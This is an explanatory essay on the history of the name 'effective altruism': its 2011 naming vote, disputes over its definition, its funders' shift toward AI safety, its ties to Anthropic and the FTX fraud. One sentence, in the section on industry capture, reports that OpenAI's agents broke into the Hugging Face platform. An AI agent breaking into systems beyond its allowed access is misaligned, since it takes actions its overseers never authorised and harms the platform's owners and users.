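# "Effective altruism": how the name was chosen, how it became tied to AI safety, and how it became a term of attack

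## How the name was chosen in 2011 and what it was defined to mean

Effective altruism (EA) is the practice of using evidence and reason to find out how to benefit others most, and then acting on the answer. It is also the name of the movement of people who try to do this. They give to charities that achieve a great deal per pound, or choose their careers with the same aim, and they work on problems as different as malaria, factory farming and the risks of artificial intelligence (AI). Seventeen people around two small Oxford organisations settled on the phrase in December 2011, when they needed a name for a new charity. Many people now connect it with AI more than with malaria. The collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX damaged the name in 2022, and by the autumn of 2026 the Trump administration was singling out the movement for attack.

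### The people and groups behind the name

The idea is older than the phrase. In 1972 the Australian philosopher Peter Singer asked readers to imagine walking past a shallow pond in which a child is drowning. Nearly everyone agrees that they ought to wade in, even if it ruins a good suit. Singer argued that people have the same duty to prevent deaths from hunger or disease, however far away, when they can do so with little sacrifice.

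That argument for giving leaves open where the money should go. According to *History of effective altruism*, an article on the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site, some colleagues in the finance industry faced this problem when they looked for good charities and found very little data. Two of them, Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld, set up GiveWell in 2007 to research charities full time.

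Toby Ord, a philosopher in Oxford, had calculated that if he earned a professor's salary and kept living like a student, he could donate enough over his lifetime to cure around 42,000 people of blindness, at about £24 each through the Fred Hollows Foundation. In November 2009 Ord, the philosopher William MacAskill, and Bernadette Young launched Giving What We Can, whose members pledge at least a tenth of their income to effective charities for the rest of their lives. Sixty-four people joined in the first year and together pledged $21 million. In February 2011 MacAskill and Ben Todd quietly started 80,000 Hours, initially called High Impact Careers, to advise people on doing good through their work.

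### A movement without a word for itself

The older names for the movement were too narrow because they left out careers. The blogger Jeff Kaufman's *A Name for a Movement?* (2012) listed the names then in circulation: effective giving, smart giving, plain "giving", optimal philanthropy, smart aid, high impact philanthropy, efficient charity and effective altruism. All but the last are about giving money, so they don't fit someone who joins the civil service or goes into malaria research because it seemed the most useful career. According to MacAskill's *The history of the term 'effective altruism'* (2014), the usual term for such a person was the joking "super-hardcore do-gooder".

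On 13 October 2011 MacAskill emailed the careers team to say that they needed a name for "someone who pursues a high impact lifestyle". The lack of one had been an obstacle, the email went on, in the "utilitarianesque community". (Utilitarianism is the view that the right act is the one that produces the most wellbeing overall.)

Giving What We Can and 80,000 Hours also needed a name for a new organisation. They wanted to hire paid staff, and around August they had decided to incorporate as a single umbrella charity to do so. Its working title was High Impact Alliance.

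After a period of brainstorming, the directors of the two groups decided in November to pool everyone's views and hold a vote, which would settle both what to call the organisation and what to call the kind of person it was for. One of the group, signing as Tom (two of the voters had that name), went through the suggestions and saw that most of them joined an ethical position to a word for optimising it. Tom split the choice into three lists and asked everyone to put together up to three names:

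- altruist, do-gooder, utilitarian, humanist, empathetic, philanthropist, consequentialist, positive, benetarian
- hardcore, dedicated, rational, professional, optimal, high impact, evidence-based, effective, biggest
- alliance, group, centre, community, institute, network, association

The shortlist had fifteen names, including Effective Utilitarian Community, Alliance for Rational Compassion, Evidence-based Charity Association, Optimal Altruists Forum and Big Visions Network. Nine of the fifteen contained "altruism" or "altruist", so the adjective was more in doubt than the noun. "Rational" appeared in four names, "optimal" in three and "effective" in only two. Michelle Hutchinson, one of the first planned employees, preferred "rational altruism". The people from Leverage Research, an American group that later organised the movement's first summit, wanted "strategic altruism". MacAskill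 was pushing for "effective altruism".

Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) won by a clear margin, and everybody accepted it because nobody had felt very strongly. MacAskill's 2014 account dates the vote to 5 December 2011. *The Definition of Effective Altruism*, an academic chapter (MacAskill, 2019), gives 3 December. The later date seems slightly more likely, because Tom's email set a Sunday evening deadline for ideas, with the shortlist to follow, and 5 December was a Monday.

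The founders meant the Centre to be only a legal entity, with no public presence. MacAskill thought effective altruism was too abstract an idea to catch on, but Mark Lee, one of the voters, and Geoff Anders of Leverage disagreed. MacAskill later said, "Time proved them correct on that point!"

### How the term spread

The name spread slowly at first. 80,000 Hours published a page on effective altruism on 5 March 2012, which was the standard introduction for a good while. A week later, Kaufman wrote a post that still listed the phrase as one of eight names and leaned towards "smart giving" or "effective giving". A new organisation, THINK, was set up that year specifically to promote effective altruism, and a Facebook group for effective altruists started in November. By 28 February 2013, Kaufman had added a note to the post saying that the community seemed to have standardised on "effective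 altruism".

MacAskill gives much of the credit to Singer, who used the term in a TED talk that went online in May 2013. But Singer gave the talk in March, after Kaufman's note. Insiders had apparently already settled on the name, and the talk probably did more to introduce it to outsiders.

MacAskill remembers GiveWell's staff using "rational altruism" for some time after the Oxford vote, but GiveWell adopted "effective altruism" in the summer of 2013. That August, its *Effective altruism* (2013) said the organisation was proud to be part of the "nascent" movement and referred readers to Singer's talk for an explanation.

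### Who said it first

The phrase was in use before Oxford adopted it. In 2014 Kaufman found it in a 2007 blog post by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk who helped found what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Yudkowsky wrote that anyone who wants to be an effective altruist has to think with "the part of your brain that processes those unexciting inky zeroes on paper", and not only with the part that pities an oil-soaked seabird. A commenter on MacAskill's account of the naming complained that it denied Yudkowsky credit, and pointed out that Ord and others at the Centre had read LessWrong, the forum that grew up around Yudkowsky's writing. Yudkowsky declined the credit in 2015, replying that there are only so many things one can call the idea, and that a single use in 2007 hardly amounted to coining a term that other people later arrived at by a more careful process.

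An older use of the term turned up in 2017. The wiki of SL4, an online community interested in the singularity (the moment when machines overtake human intelligence), had a page titled "EffectiveAltruism" that dates from January 2003. Its author, who signed as Anand, wrote that giving $1,000 to an AIDS foundation is a good deed, but that if the donor knows of a use for the money that would help humanity far more and for longer, that use is more altruistic, even if it is less moving. The best example Anand knew of was work on the singularity, described on the page as "the most effectively altruistic forms of work that one can presently do".

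There is little evidence that the name came from the wiki. None of the emails that MacAskill quotes mentions it, and Tom's lists show how easily the phrase can be made by combining a few nouns and adjectives. The page is more important for its content. Nearly nine years before the vote, it used the phrase, argued that donors should be guided by the size of the benefit rather than by their feelings, and concluded that the best cause was advanced AI. The phrase was therefore linked to AI before the movement existed, even if the founders in Oxford knew nothing about the page.

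### From a name to a definition

The voters chose a name and left it undefined. For some years each organisation supplied its own meaning, and the differences were real.

GiveWell understood effective altruism as trying to do "as much good as possible with each dollar and each hour", which it took to require choosing a cause by its promise instead of one's existing passions, treating every belief as open to debate, and taking unconventional routes seriously. Singer made the moral claim that a fully ethical life involves doing the most good one can. An early explainer from 80,000 Hours was much less demanding. *What is an effective altruist?* (2014) describes Lizzie, who cares about climate change and works out that she would achieve more by earning money at a hedge fund and donating it than by becoming a middling climate scientist, but dreads the hedge fund job. She can turn it down and still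 be an effective altruist, because being one only requires her to take the consequences of her choices seriously. Singer's definition would probably be harder on her.

Helen Toner, who later sat on the board of OpenAI, thought that the search for a definition was a mistake. In *Effective Altruism is a Question (not an ideology)* (2014), Toner compared the movement with feminism, secularism and libertarianism. Toner saw each of those as an answer to a question, such as whether men and women should be equal (yes) or how large a part government should play in private life (a small one), but argued that effective altruism is only a question: "How can I do the most good, with the resources available to me?"

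Toner therefore advised members to treat their favoured causes as best guesses and to sincerely want outsiders to persuade them of something better. She also advised them not to call themselves "effective altruists". To a stranger, "I am an effective altruist" sounds like a boast about results, whereas "I am a feminist" tells people what views the speaker holds. Toner found even the movement's name slightly impudent, since it suggests that everyone else's altruism doesn't work. One commenter agreed about the label but used it anyway because they had no better one. Another feared that "effective altruists" would stick unless somebody came up with something catchier, and the label did stick.

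### MacAskill's definition, clause by clause

MacAskill made the most careful attempt to define the term in a 2019 chapter, where he treated definition as a kind of engineering. He wanted a useful concept that matched what people in the movement were doing and what its leaders understood by it, and that people with many different moral views could adopt. His definition has two parts. The first describes a research field that tries to find out, by evidence and careful reasoning, how to maximise the good that a fixed amount of money or time can do, where "the good" is tentatively understood in "impartial welfarist terms". The second describes a social movement that uses those findings to try to improve the world.

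MacAskill uses *maximising* to mean doing the most good with whatever a person gives, not giving more. Under this definition, somebody who gives 2 per cent of their income with great care is practising effective altruism, and nobody has a duty to give 10 per cent, or anything at all.

MacAskill left that duty out on purpose. In a 2015 survey of the movement's leaders, 80 per cent opposed including any requirement of sacrifice in the definition and 12.5 per cent wanted one. Giving What We Can had also found that people took its pledge more readily when it was framed as an opportunity than as an obligation. The wider movement was less sure. In a 2017 survey with 1,843 respondents, 56.5 per cent thought of effective altruism more as a duty or obligation and 37.7 per cent more as an opportunity, though the survey was open to anyone and did not include "both" as an answer that year.

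MacAskill counts surveys, theoretical models and rigorous argument as *evidence and careful reasoning*, along with randomised trials. Trials cannot settle some questions, such as how likely human extinction is over the next two centuries.

*Welfarist* means that doing good consists in making lives go better. *Impartial* means that everyone's wellbeing counts equally. MacAskill defines this formally: two worlds, A and B, that contain the same finite set of individuals are equally good if each individual in A can be paired, one to one, with an individual in B who has the same level of wellbeing. Suppose that in A Ann's wellbeing is 9 and Ben's is 3, while in B Ann has 3 and Ben has 9. Under this condition the two worlds are equally good, because only who has which level of wellbeing has changed. The condition does not determine how either compares with a world where both have 6. A utilitarian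 who adds up wellbeing is indifferent, because the total is 12 in all three worlds, while an egalitarian prefers the world where both have 6. Both can accept the condition, which is why MacAskill denies that effective altruism is utilitarianism under another name, even though 52.8 per cent of respondents in the 2017 survey leaned towards utilitarianism.

The clause still excludes people who value art or biodiversity for its own sake, or who count a fellow citizen for more than a foreigner. MacAskill wanted some such limit because a definition open to any view of the good would admit white supremacists. The clause was the least popular part of the definition among the leaders, with 52.5 per cent for it and 25 per cent against.

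The word *tentatively* marks the focus on wellbeing as a working assumption. If the movement came to believe that the best way to do good was to promote something other than wellbeing, MacAskill would change the definition to refer to "doing good" instead of "benefiting others".

The Centre's own wording for the general public is plainer. It describes effective altruism as using evidence and reason to work out how to "benefit others as much as possible", and then acting on the answer. By 2021 its website had divided this into "an intellectual project" and "a practical project", as the EA Forum's *Definition of effective altruism* quotes it. Giving What We Can's *What is effective altruism?* makes the same division and also presents effective altruism "as a question".

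### Does "a question" hide the answers?

Unlike a question, a movement has offices, funders and favourite causes. One critic within the movement replied to Toner in 2019 that even the choice of question reveals many assumptions. A Marxist might ask which institutions keep people poor, and a Kantian might ask what we owe them. Someone who asks how to do the most good already assumes two things that many thoughtful people do not believe: that bednets and law reform can be compared on one scale, and that the size of a benefit matters more than any history between the giver and the receiver.

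The answers have also been steadier than the slogan suggests. In May 2013, *What is effective altruism*, a post on an Oxford ethics blog, listed the causes that effective altruists thought most important: global poverty, factory farming and the long-term future of life on Earth. Six years later, MacAskill's chapter listed extreme poverty, factory farming and existential risk, meaning threats of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's potential. This is weaker evidence of settled commitments than it looks, since a good answer should last a few years. But MacAskill also in effect described a movement with such commitments, one he thought unlikely in the foreseeable future to take up art or biodiversity as ends in themselves, or to put righting an injustice ahead of another act that did more good overall.

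Other people close to the movement have noticed the mismatch. *Clarifying the core of Effective Altruism* calls it odd that MacAskill's definition makes no moral claim, since a belief in the importance of morality is a large part of what members share. In December 2022, a sympathetic outsider wrote in *Learning from non-EAs who seek to do good* that, after a year of close contact, effective altruism had mostly looked like a community built on an ideology, although many members said they wanted it to be a question.

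The harshest version comes from Gleiberman (2023), in *Effective Altruism and the strategic ambiguity of 'doing good'*, a study of 4,836 texts by the movement's organisations, members and funders. Gleiberman argues that vague phrases such as "doing good" let two projects share one name: charity for the global poor, which brings in recruits and credibility, and an inner programme centred on AI and existential risk. The texts show that both projects existed early on. It is harder to establish from documents alone whether anybody meant to mislead, and Gleiberman chose not to interview members, expecting them to be less candid in interviews than on their own forums. Gleiberman describes the agenda as "hidden in plain sight", and the Oxford blog post of 2013 openly presented the long-term future alongside poverty.

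Toner had conceded part of the objection early on, agreeing with a commenter that the question comes with a method (impartiality, open comparison of options, humility, evidence) and saying that a rewritten essay would include it. Toner also explained that the essay was meant to change "the feeling or connotations" around the term, not to define it formally. MacAskill's definition openly states its commitments to impartiality and welfare and marks them as open to revision, so the charge of concealment applies much more to the slogan than to the definition. Neither describes the movement as an outsider meets it, through the causes it funds and the people who speak for it.

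Toner's essay ends by separating the question from the movement. Toner could imagine one day disagreeing with the people who identify with the "EA movement", but not giving up the question. That is a healthy attitude for a member, but it also means that nothing the movement does can count against the name, and defenders still use this distinction that way. In October 2026, when the Trump administration was attacking effective altruists by name, Olvera's *Effective Altruism is about asking questions* answered that the public was judging the movement by "its loudest minority".

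## How effective altruism moved from global poverty into AI safety

In 2013 the long-term future was only one of effective altruism's three main causes. By 2026 the movement's largest funder expected to commit more than $1 billion to AI safety in one year, and an AI company with many sympathisers on its staff had gone public at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. The change began with an argument about where a donation does the most good, and people then redirected their money and careers accordingly.

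### The argument

Effective altruists usually compare causes by scale, neglectedness and tractability. Scale is how much good it would do to solve the problem. Neglectedness is how little money and work already go into it, which matters because the first million dollars usually buys more than the hundredth. Tractability is how much of the problem extra effort would solve. Written as a formula, the test is:

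good done per extra dollar = (good done ÷ share of problem solved) × (share of problem solved ÷ percentage rise in resources) × (percentage rise in resources ÷ extra dollar)

Effective altruists compare causes by multiplying their scale, tractability and neglectedness, so a cause can score low on one and still rank above others. Malaria scores well on tractability because bednets work. AI risk looked far less tractable, but the possible loss was enormous and hardly anyone was working on it in the early 2010s.

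Longtermism, the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority, makes the scale even larger. Its supporters reason that people born in a thousand years matter as much as people alive now and could vastly outnumber them, and that some actions today affect whether those future people will exist. On this view, preventing human extinction protects everyone who might ever live.

A rough calculation shows how this can favour AI over malaria. GiveWell puts donations to its current top charities at around $1.4 billion and expects them to save over 340,000 lives, or about $4,100 a life. Now suppose, purely for illustration, that a $10 million project lowers the chance of human extinction by one in a million. With 8 billion people alive, the project saves 8,000 lives in expectation, though it will almost certainly save nobody. The cost is $1,250 per expected life, less than a third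 of GiveWell's figure. The project would match GiveWell's figure if it cut the risk by about three in ten million.

This version counts only people now alive, so a person can accept it and still reject longtermism. Someone who also counts 800 billion people yet to be born would need a reduction of only about three in a billion.

The main objection is that nobody can measure such a probability. Humanity has never gone extinct, so there is no past frequency to base an estimate on, and no trial could compare a world that received the grant with one that didn't. The result also depends heavily on the guess, and few people can intuitively tell the assumed probability from one in a hundred million. If the smaller figure is right, the project costs $125,000 per expected life, about thirty times as much as GiveWell's charities.

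Defenders reply that rejecting the project also relies on a guess, that the reduction in risk is below three in ten million. They can also start from the total risk, which is easier to argue about. Joe Carlsmith, in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025), puts the chance that advanced AI destroys humanity's future in double digits. If it is 10 per cent, the $10 million only has to remove about three millionths of that risk to match GiveWell.

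Open Philanthropy, the movement's largest funder, tried to make these guesses more rigorous. Carlsmith joined in 2019 and later led a team that investigated a hypothesis once summarised as "AI soon, AI fast, AI big, AI bad." Its members wrote long reports on when powerful AI might arrive, how quickly it might improve, how much economic growth it could cause and whether it might seize power. They hoped to give outsiders work that a sceptic could check and dispute, like GiveWell's public reports on bednets.

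The reply is effective against anyone who treats an unmeasured risk as zero, but weaker against the worry that a grant might make things worse. A bednet is very unlikely to cause malaria, whereas money and talent put into AI can speed up the technology the donor fears. Open Philanthropy faced this problem with its first very large AI grant.

### The money

In March 2017 Open Philanthropy (2017) recommended giving OpenAI, then a young non-profit, $30 million over three years. In return, Holden Karnofsky, who had co-founded GiveWell and now ran Open Philanthropy, joined OpenAI's board, where he and one other director would oversee its safety and governance work. OpenAI had first asked about funding for safety research, and Open Philanthropy responded with this proposal. It expected most of the benefit to come from the partnership, in which Karnofsky would visit about once a week, rather than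 from the money.

Open Philanthropy made another expected-value argument. It thought that if AI transformed the world within 20 years, OpenAI was fairly likely to be extraordinarily important and to have far more influence than groups that worked only on risk. It was willing to pay a lot for a small chance of shaping what OpenAI did. Open Philanthropy also disclosed that OpenAI researchers Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano were its technical advisers and shared a house with Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela.

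In *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, Hoffman (2017) calculated that Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI was larger than all its other AI safety grants combined. Since OpenAI had other sources of money, Hoffman suspected that the grant's real value to it was the endorsement of a respected safety funder. Later critics blamed OpenAI for accelerating AI and leaving less time to prepare. The benefits of a board seat are hard to see from outside, so the grant is still difficult to evaluate.

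Open Philanthropy has since greatly expanded its AI work, and in November 2025 it became Coefficient Giving. According to its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), it committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and building up the field in 2024, $351 million in 2025, and $352 million in August 2026 alone.

Other donors give differently. In *Updates on the effective giving ecosystem 2026*, a memo for Giving What We Can, Moore (2026) estimated where about $2 billion went in 2025. Moore produced the breakdown with help from Claude, Anthropic's AI model, and calls it rough.

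| Giving in 2025 | Global health | Global catastrophic risks | Animal welfare | Climate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All groups (about $2 billion) | 50% | 30% | 10% | 5% |
| Coefficient Giving (about $1 billion) | 35% | 50% | 10% | not listed |
| GiveWell (about $490 million) | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Everyone else (about $490 million) | 40% | 20% | 10% | 20% |

Global catastrophic risks include pandemics as well as AI. Their share of the total rose from about 20 per cent in 2024, but half the money still went to global health. People who associate "effective altruism" with AI are thinking of its largest funder more than its donors as a whole. Some funders concentrate even more on AI. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025) puts AI's share of that year's grants from the Survival and Flourishing Fund at about 86 per cent.

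Estimates of spending by cause differ. Jacob Davis's *Effective Altruism Is Increasingly Just Funding Itself* (Jacobin, 2026) reports that Coefficient Giving spent about $840 million in 2025, including nearly $490 million on long-term and existential risks and $150 million on global health. Moore's percentages imply about $350 million for global health. Part of the gap may come from grants that pass through GiveWell. An earlier compilation, *Historical EA funding data* (2025), excluded such grants from Open Philanthropy's total to avoid counting them twice, and Davis's source may do the same. A commenter on that compilation pointed out that many foundations fund the same charities without calling themselves effective altruists, so any total for "EA money" depends on which funders the compiler includes.

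### The people

Donations can be evidence of what funders believe, but they are weak evidence of what ordinary members believe. In the 2019 EA Survey, three years before ChatGPT was released, global poverty was still the most popular single cause. But when respondents had to choose between broad groups of causes, the long-term future came first, and the more involved members were, the more they favoured AI.

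In March 2025 the careers group 80,000 Hours announced that it would concentrate on helping the world handle artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. A post from the same year, *The soul of EA is in trouble*, described a "tidal wave" of people who had once called themselves effective altruists and now said only that they worked on AI safety. According to the post, they felt that effective altruism had pointed them to the right problem and that they no longer needed it.

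William MacAskill wrote in *Effective altruism in the age of AGI* (2025) that AI safety groups were often displacing effective altruism groups at universities, and that some people regarded effective altruism as a "legacy movement". Others wanted to go back to global health, animal welfare and giving. MacAskill proposed a "third way", in which the movement would address the whole transition to a world with AGI, including problems that most AI safety researchers don't work on: whether AI systems have interests that matter morally, how a small group might use AI to seize power, and who gets to use outer space.

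This proposal depends largely on neglectedness. MacAskill noted that technical safety researchers could start on around $1 million a year at some companies, including shares, so ordinary incentives now draw people into the field. An extra person might therefore do more good working on something nobody else was paying for. MacAskill suggested that about 15 per cent of the movement should work mainly on causes outside the classic list for now, rising to 30 per cent or more. MacAskill also denied having left effective altruism for AI, and described the AI work as what its principles recommend in a rapidly changing world.

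In late 2025 Carlsmith left Open Philanthropy for Anthropic to help design the written principles that describe how Claude should think and behave. Karnofsky also works at Anthropic.

Anthropic's links with the movement go back much further. Moore reports that Dario Amodei, now its chief executive, took Giving What We Can's 10 per cent pledge as a student. *With Anthropic's IPO, Effective Altruism Is Ascendant. Which Is Bad* (Shultz, 2026), a hostile but detailed piece, draws on a New York Times investigation that traced Amodei's involvement to 2008. In a 2010 post for GiveWell, Amodei compared giving $10,000 to a tuberculosis group with giving it to a group that vaccinated children, and guessed that an adult's death was two or three times worse than an infant's. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, married Karnofsky, and their 2017 wedding website described both as excited about effective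 altruism. Both Amodeis now distance themselves from the label.

Early investors in Anthropic came from effective altruist circles. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who funds work on existential risk, led its first investment round in 2021. Dustin Moskovitz, whose fortune pays for most of Coefficient Giving's grants, also took part, and the cryptocurrency exchange FTX invested the following year.

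### What the flotation changed

Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) report in *AISN #86* that Anthropic raised more than $81 billion on 19 November 2026 in the largest flotation on record. The $1.5 trillion valuation made many of its staff very rich. Shultz notes that the company encourages new employees to commit part of their shares to charity, and cites reports that some staff intend to give to groups linked with effective altruism. Moore had warned in May that nobody knew when this money would arrive, or whether its owners would give it away according to the movement's principles.

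Charities had started planning around the money well before the AI companies' shares began trading. In *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, Stan (2026) estimated the next wave of funding at $40 billion a year and said that it depended on two stock market listings. In notes from October, *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Chen (2026) asked how likely the leading AI companies were to lose about 80 per cent of their value within two years. Chen suspected that Tallinn, Moskovitz and the companies' own employees were heavily exposed to AI.

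Global health funding now depends on the same fortunes. In July, Coefficient Giving's *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell's Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026) explained why the funder had raised its allocation from the $175 million it promised seven months earlier. Coefficient Giving expected to have much more money in future, mostly because of "some extremely volatile assets", and wanted charities to grow in time to use it. It also thought that AI, if all went well, might make the world so rich that later donations to global health would matter less. The Against Malaria Foundation's *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments* (2026) announces that shares in AI companies will help pay for bednets.

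### Has the industry captured the movement?

In *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, Williams (2026) argues that the movement has grown too close to AI companies, and too willing to hand the future over to AI, to restrain either. AlgorithmWatch, a group that studies the social effects of automated systems, makes the related complaint that longtermism and effective altruism receive outsized resources because they suit Silicon Valley's ambitions.

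Davis's Jacobin article accepts that bednets are a good use of a donation, but argues that AI safety no longer passes the movement's own test. Davis says the problem isn't tractable, because nobody has a reliable technical plan for safe AI, and the field isn't neglected, because it includes a $1.5 trillion company. In Davis's view, safety research has also made AI more capable, and the grants for it mainly support a small subculture, through fellowships, conferences and think tanks that effective altruists run for one another.

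The point about neglect mixes up spending on building AI with spending on controlling it, and the first can be huge while the second is small. Investors bought Anthropic's shares for its products and profits. Still, MacAskill concedes in his remark about million-dollar salaries that parts of safety research are much less neglected than they were. The point about tractability is harder to answer. Carlsmith agrees that no company has an adequate plan for building superintelligence safely, and describes the best available plan as getting lucky or getting AI systems to solve the problem. A problem's very large scale can make up for low tractability, but only if working on it reduces the danger at all.

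The global health figures are evidence against the title of Davis's article. A week after it appeared, Reid (2026) announced in *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell's Recommendations for 2027–2028* that Coefficient Giving would raise its total commitment to $4.5 billion over three years, including $2 billion for malaria. Its 2026 commitment to GiveWell's recommendations is about as large as its planned spending on AI safety that year. GiveWell (2026) estimates that the money it directed in 2025 will save 86,000 lives. However, donating to prevent malaria is not evidence that the same donors will stand up to an AI company.

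Carlsmith's case for joining Anthropic deals with that question more directly. A leading company can do things that outsiders cannot, such as testing safety methods on the most advanced models, sharing evidence of danger and showing regulators good practice. Carlsmith thinks these benefits probably outweigh Anthropic's contribution to the race, and feels worse about a world without the company. Carlsmith also thinks a person can do good inside an organisation that is harmful on the whole.

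The essay concedes several objections to working at Anthropic. Carlsmith says that Anthropic has a serious chance of helping to cause human extinction, that no private company should be able to impose such a risk, and that Anthropic already employs a worrying share of the people who care about safety. Their salaries and shares could bias their judgement. Carlsmith kept the right to write freely about AI in general but needs approval to write about the job. One commenter said that the essay read as a full justification for not working at Anthropic. Another thought that Carlsmith had weighed the same considerations differently.

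Carlsmith comes closest to the critics' concern in a footnote to the essay, where he is wary of any hope that relies on Anthropic doing the right thing when that would cripple its business. If that wariness is justified, insiders can improve a good deal at the margin but may fail at the moment that matters most. Outside scrutiny then matters more, and it has some of the same funders. Redwood Research, which Stan says runs on a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving, investigated how OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in 2026. That counts against the strongest version of the capture charge, though an equally searching investigation of Anthropic would be a better test.

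Many people in AI safety do not want to be associated with Anthropic. The day before the company's flotation, a coalition led by the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, published *The MisAnthropic Statement* (2026), which calls Anthropic "not a safe AI company". It accuses Anthropic of using its reputation for safety to attract investors and staff while racing to build AI that improves itself. *'Not a safe AI company'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the Center also accused Anthropic of dropping its promises to pause unilaterally and of lobbying to weaken safety bills.

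Over 1,000 people have signed the statement, including the leaders of PauseAI, which campaigns to halt the development of advanced AI, and Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Émile Torres, a prominent critic of longtermism, and Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement for building AI as fast as possible, also signed. The signers' views vary too much for the list to show what AI safety researchers in general think of effective altruism, which the statement never mentions. But Soares and Dan Hendrycks, the Center's director, have devoted their careers to AI risk, and they regard the company with the closest ties to effective altruism as part of the danger.

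## What the FTX collapse did to the name, and who stopped using it

Four years before Anthropic's flotation, many effective altruists expected another company, the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, to pay for much of their work. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, was then the movement's best-known donor.

### From earning to give to a fraud conviction

Bankman-Fried had followed the movement's career advice. In 2012, as a student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, he had lunch with William MacAskill, who suggested "earning to give", which means taking a very well-paid job to donate much of the pay. According to The Week's *What crypto's collapse means for effective altruism and long-termism*, he then joined the trading firm Jane Street, started a hedge fund and became a multi-billionaire through FTX.

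In February 2022 FTX's charitable foundation launched the Future Fund, which paid for work on AI safety, pandemics and other threats to the long-term future. MacAskill advised it, and by autumn it had committed about $160 million. Matt Reardon, then a career adviser at 80,000 Hours, remembers 2022 as a time when anyone with a plausible idea could get funding and go to the San Francisco Bay Area to carry it out.

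FTX had been passing its customers' deposits to Bankman-Fried's hedge fund, Alameda Research. When customers rushed to withdraw their money in early November 2022, the exchange could not pay them, and it filed for bankruptcy on 11 November. The Future Fund's staff had resigned the day before. A New York jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud and conspiracy in November 2023, and a judge sentenced him to 25 years in prison in March 2024. Effective Ventures, the charity that housed CEA, agreed to pay the bankruptcy estate about $26.8 million, which was everything it had received from FTX and its foundation in 2022.

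The fraud hurt the name more than most donors' crimes would have, because Bankman-Fried had presented the fortune itself as effective altruism in practice. Reardon calls FTX's use of the movement's logo "one of the most brazen acts of moral self-licensure in history". Torres (2026) goes further in *Anthropic's IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough*, saying the movement "produced" Bankman-Fried. That is a fair account of his choice of career, but nobody had advised him to take customers' deposits. The association has lasted. In 2026 Manifund, a fundraising body within the movement, hired Caroline Ellison, the former head of Alameda and a convicted fraudster, for its administrative staff. Jacobin reports that this caused "considerable uproar".

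### What members thought and did

Rethink Priorities, a research group that runs the movement's annual survey, asked 1,312 people about FTX in December 2022. They rated their satisfaction with the community out of 10 and recalled their satisfaction at the start of November. The average fell by 0.54 points. Of the 951 people who gave both ratings, 43 per cent had become less satisfied (usually by one point), 53 per cent had not changed and 4 per cent had become more satisfied, according to a breakdown posted under Ben West's *How has FTX's collapse affected public perception of EA?* (2023).

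One reader of the results argued that half a point is larger than it sounds, because people who would give a community 3 out of 10 have mostly left it and don't answer its surveys, so nearly all the scores fall between 7 and 9.5.

Members were much more worried about the movement than about its ideas. Because of the crisis, 58 per cent had concerns about its central organisations and 55 per cent about the community and its norms, but only 25 per cent about the movement's principles. About 31 per cent had substantially lost trust in its leaders or public figures, and 38 per cent said they were less likely to associate themselves publicly with effective altruism.

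That last response was more common among people who gave high priority to global poverty and mental health than among those who favoured long-term causes such as AI risk. If people acted on it, the collapse would have tied the name more closely to AI by driving off those who least associated the two. However, the survey measured intentions and doesn't show who left.

The survey, like others about a scandal, may also be skewed because angry people may be keener to answer or may already have left the movement. Rethink Priorities was somewhat reassured by the response rate. About 80 per cent of those invited to answer the FTX questions agreed, close to the 83 per cent who had agreed to other optional questions before the collapse.

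The timing is a bigger problem. In March 2023 *Time* reported that several of the movement's leaders had heard warnings about Bankman-Fried years earlier, and other scandals followed. *Updates on Community Health Survey Results* (Moss, Elsey and Sleegers, 2024) reports a follow-up survey from December 2023 and January 2024, in which members' average satisfaction was 6.77, down from 6.99 at the end of 2022. It suggests that satisfaction may have reached its lowest point during 2023 and then partly recovered, but respondents also remembered being less satisfied just after the collapse than members had reported at the time. The size of the fall is uncertain too, because West's summary puts satisfaction after the collapse at about 7.5, which would make the drop over the following year more than three times as large.

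The FTX collapse does not explain all of the dissatisfaction. Among people who gave reasons for being dissatisfied, 18 per cent called scandals very important. Slightly more named each of three other reasons: the choice of causes, leadership, and justice and diversity. Sixteen per cent named too much focus on AI and the long-term future.

In the follow-up survey, 31 per cent of respondents said they had stopped referring to "EA" while still promoting its projects or ideas, which was the most common reaction. Fifteen per cent had temporarily stopped promoting EA, 6.3 per cent had stopped permanently, and only 2.5 per cent had stopped donating.

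The collapse hurt recruitment more than it hurt members' loyalty. In 2023 new Giving What We Can pledges were about 70 per cent below the previous year's, and the movement's newsletter, which had been gaining nearly 300 subscribers a month, began losing about 150 a month. Some of this decline may be due to the loss of FTX's funding for growth rather than damage to the movement's reputation.

### What outsiders noticed

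Few students connected the movement with FTX. Rethink Priorities surveyed university students between November 2022 and February 2023 and found 233 who had come across effective altruism. When asked what it meant and where they had first heard of it, 13 (5.6 per cent) mentioned FTX or Bankman-Fried. West first reported 18, then corrected the figure because five of those students had not encountered effective altruism.

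One commenter pointed out that these questions would miss many people whose opinion had fallen. A student who first heard of effective altruism in a philosophy class in 2021 would report that, even if the fraud had since put them off. A direct question about their concerns would have been a better test. The survey also took place before the trial. But the people running student groups seemed to agree that little had changed. In May 2023 they rated their worry about how their campus saw them at 3.8 out of 10, and the two who mentioned FTX said they had seen no effect.

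Evidence on donors is anecdotal. Fundraisers for organisations connected to Effective Ventures told West that a couple of large donors had become more cautious about paying to build the movement, a few others had stepped in to replace that funding, and most were largely unchanged. West guessed that fundraising for particular causes was hardly harmed.

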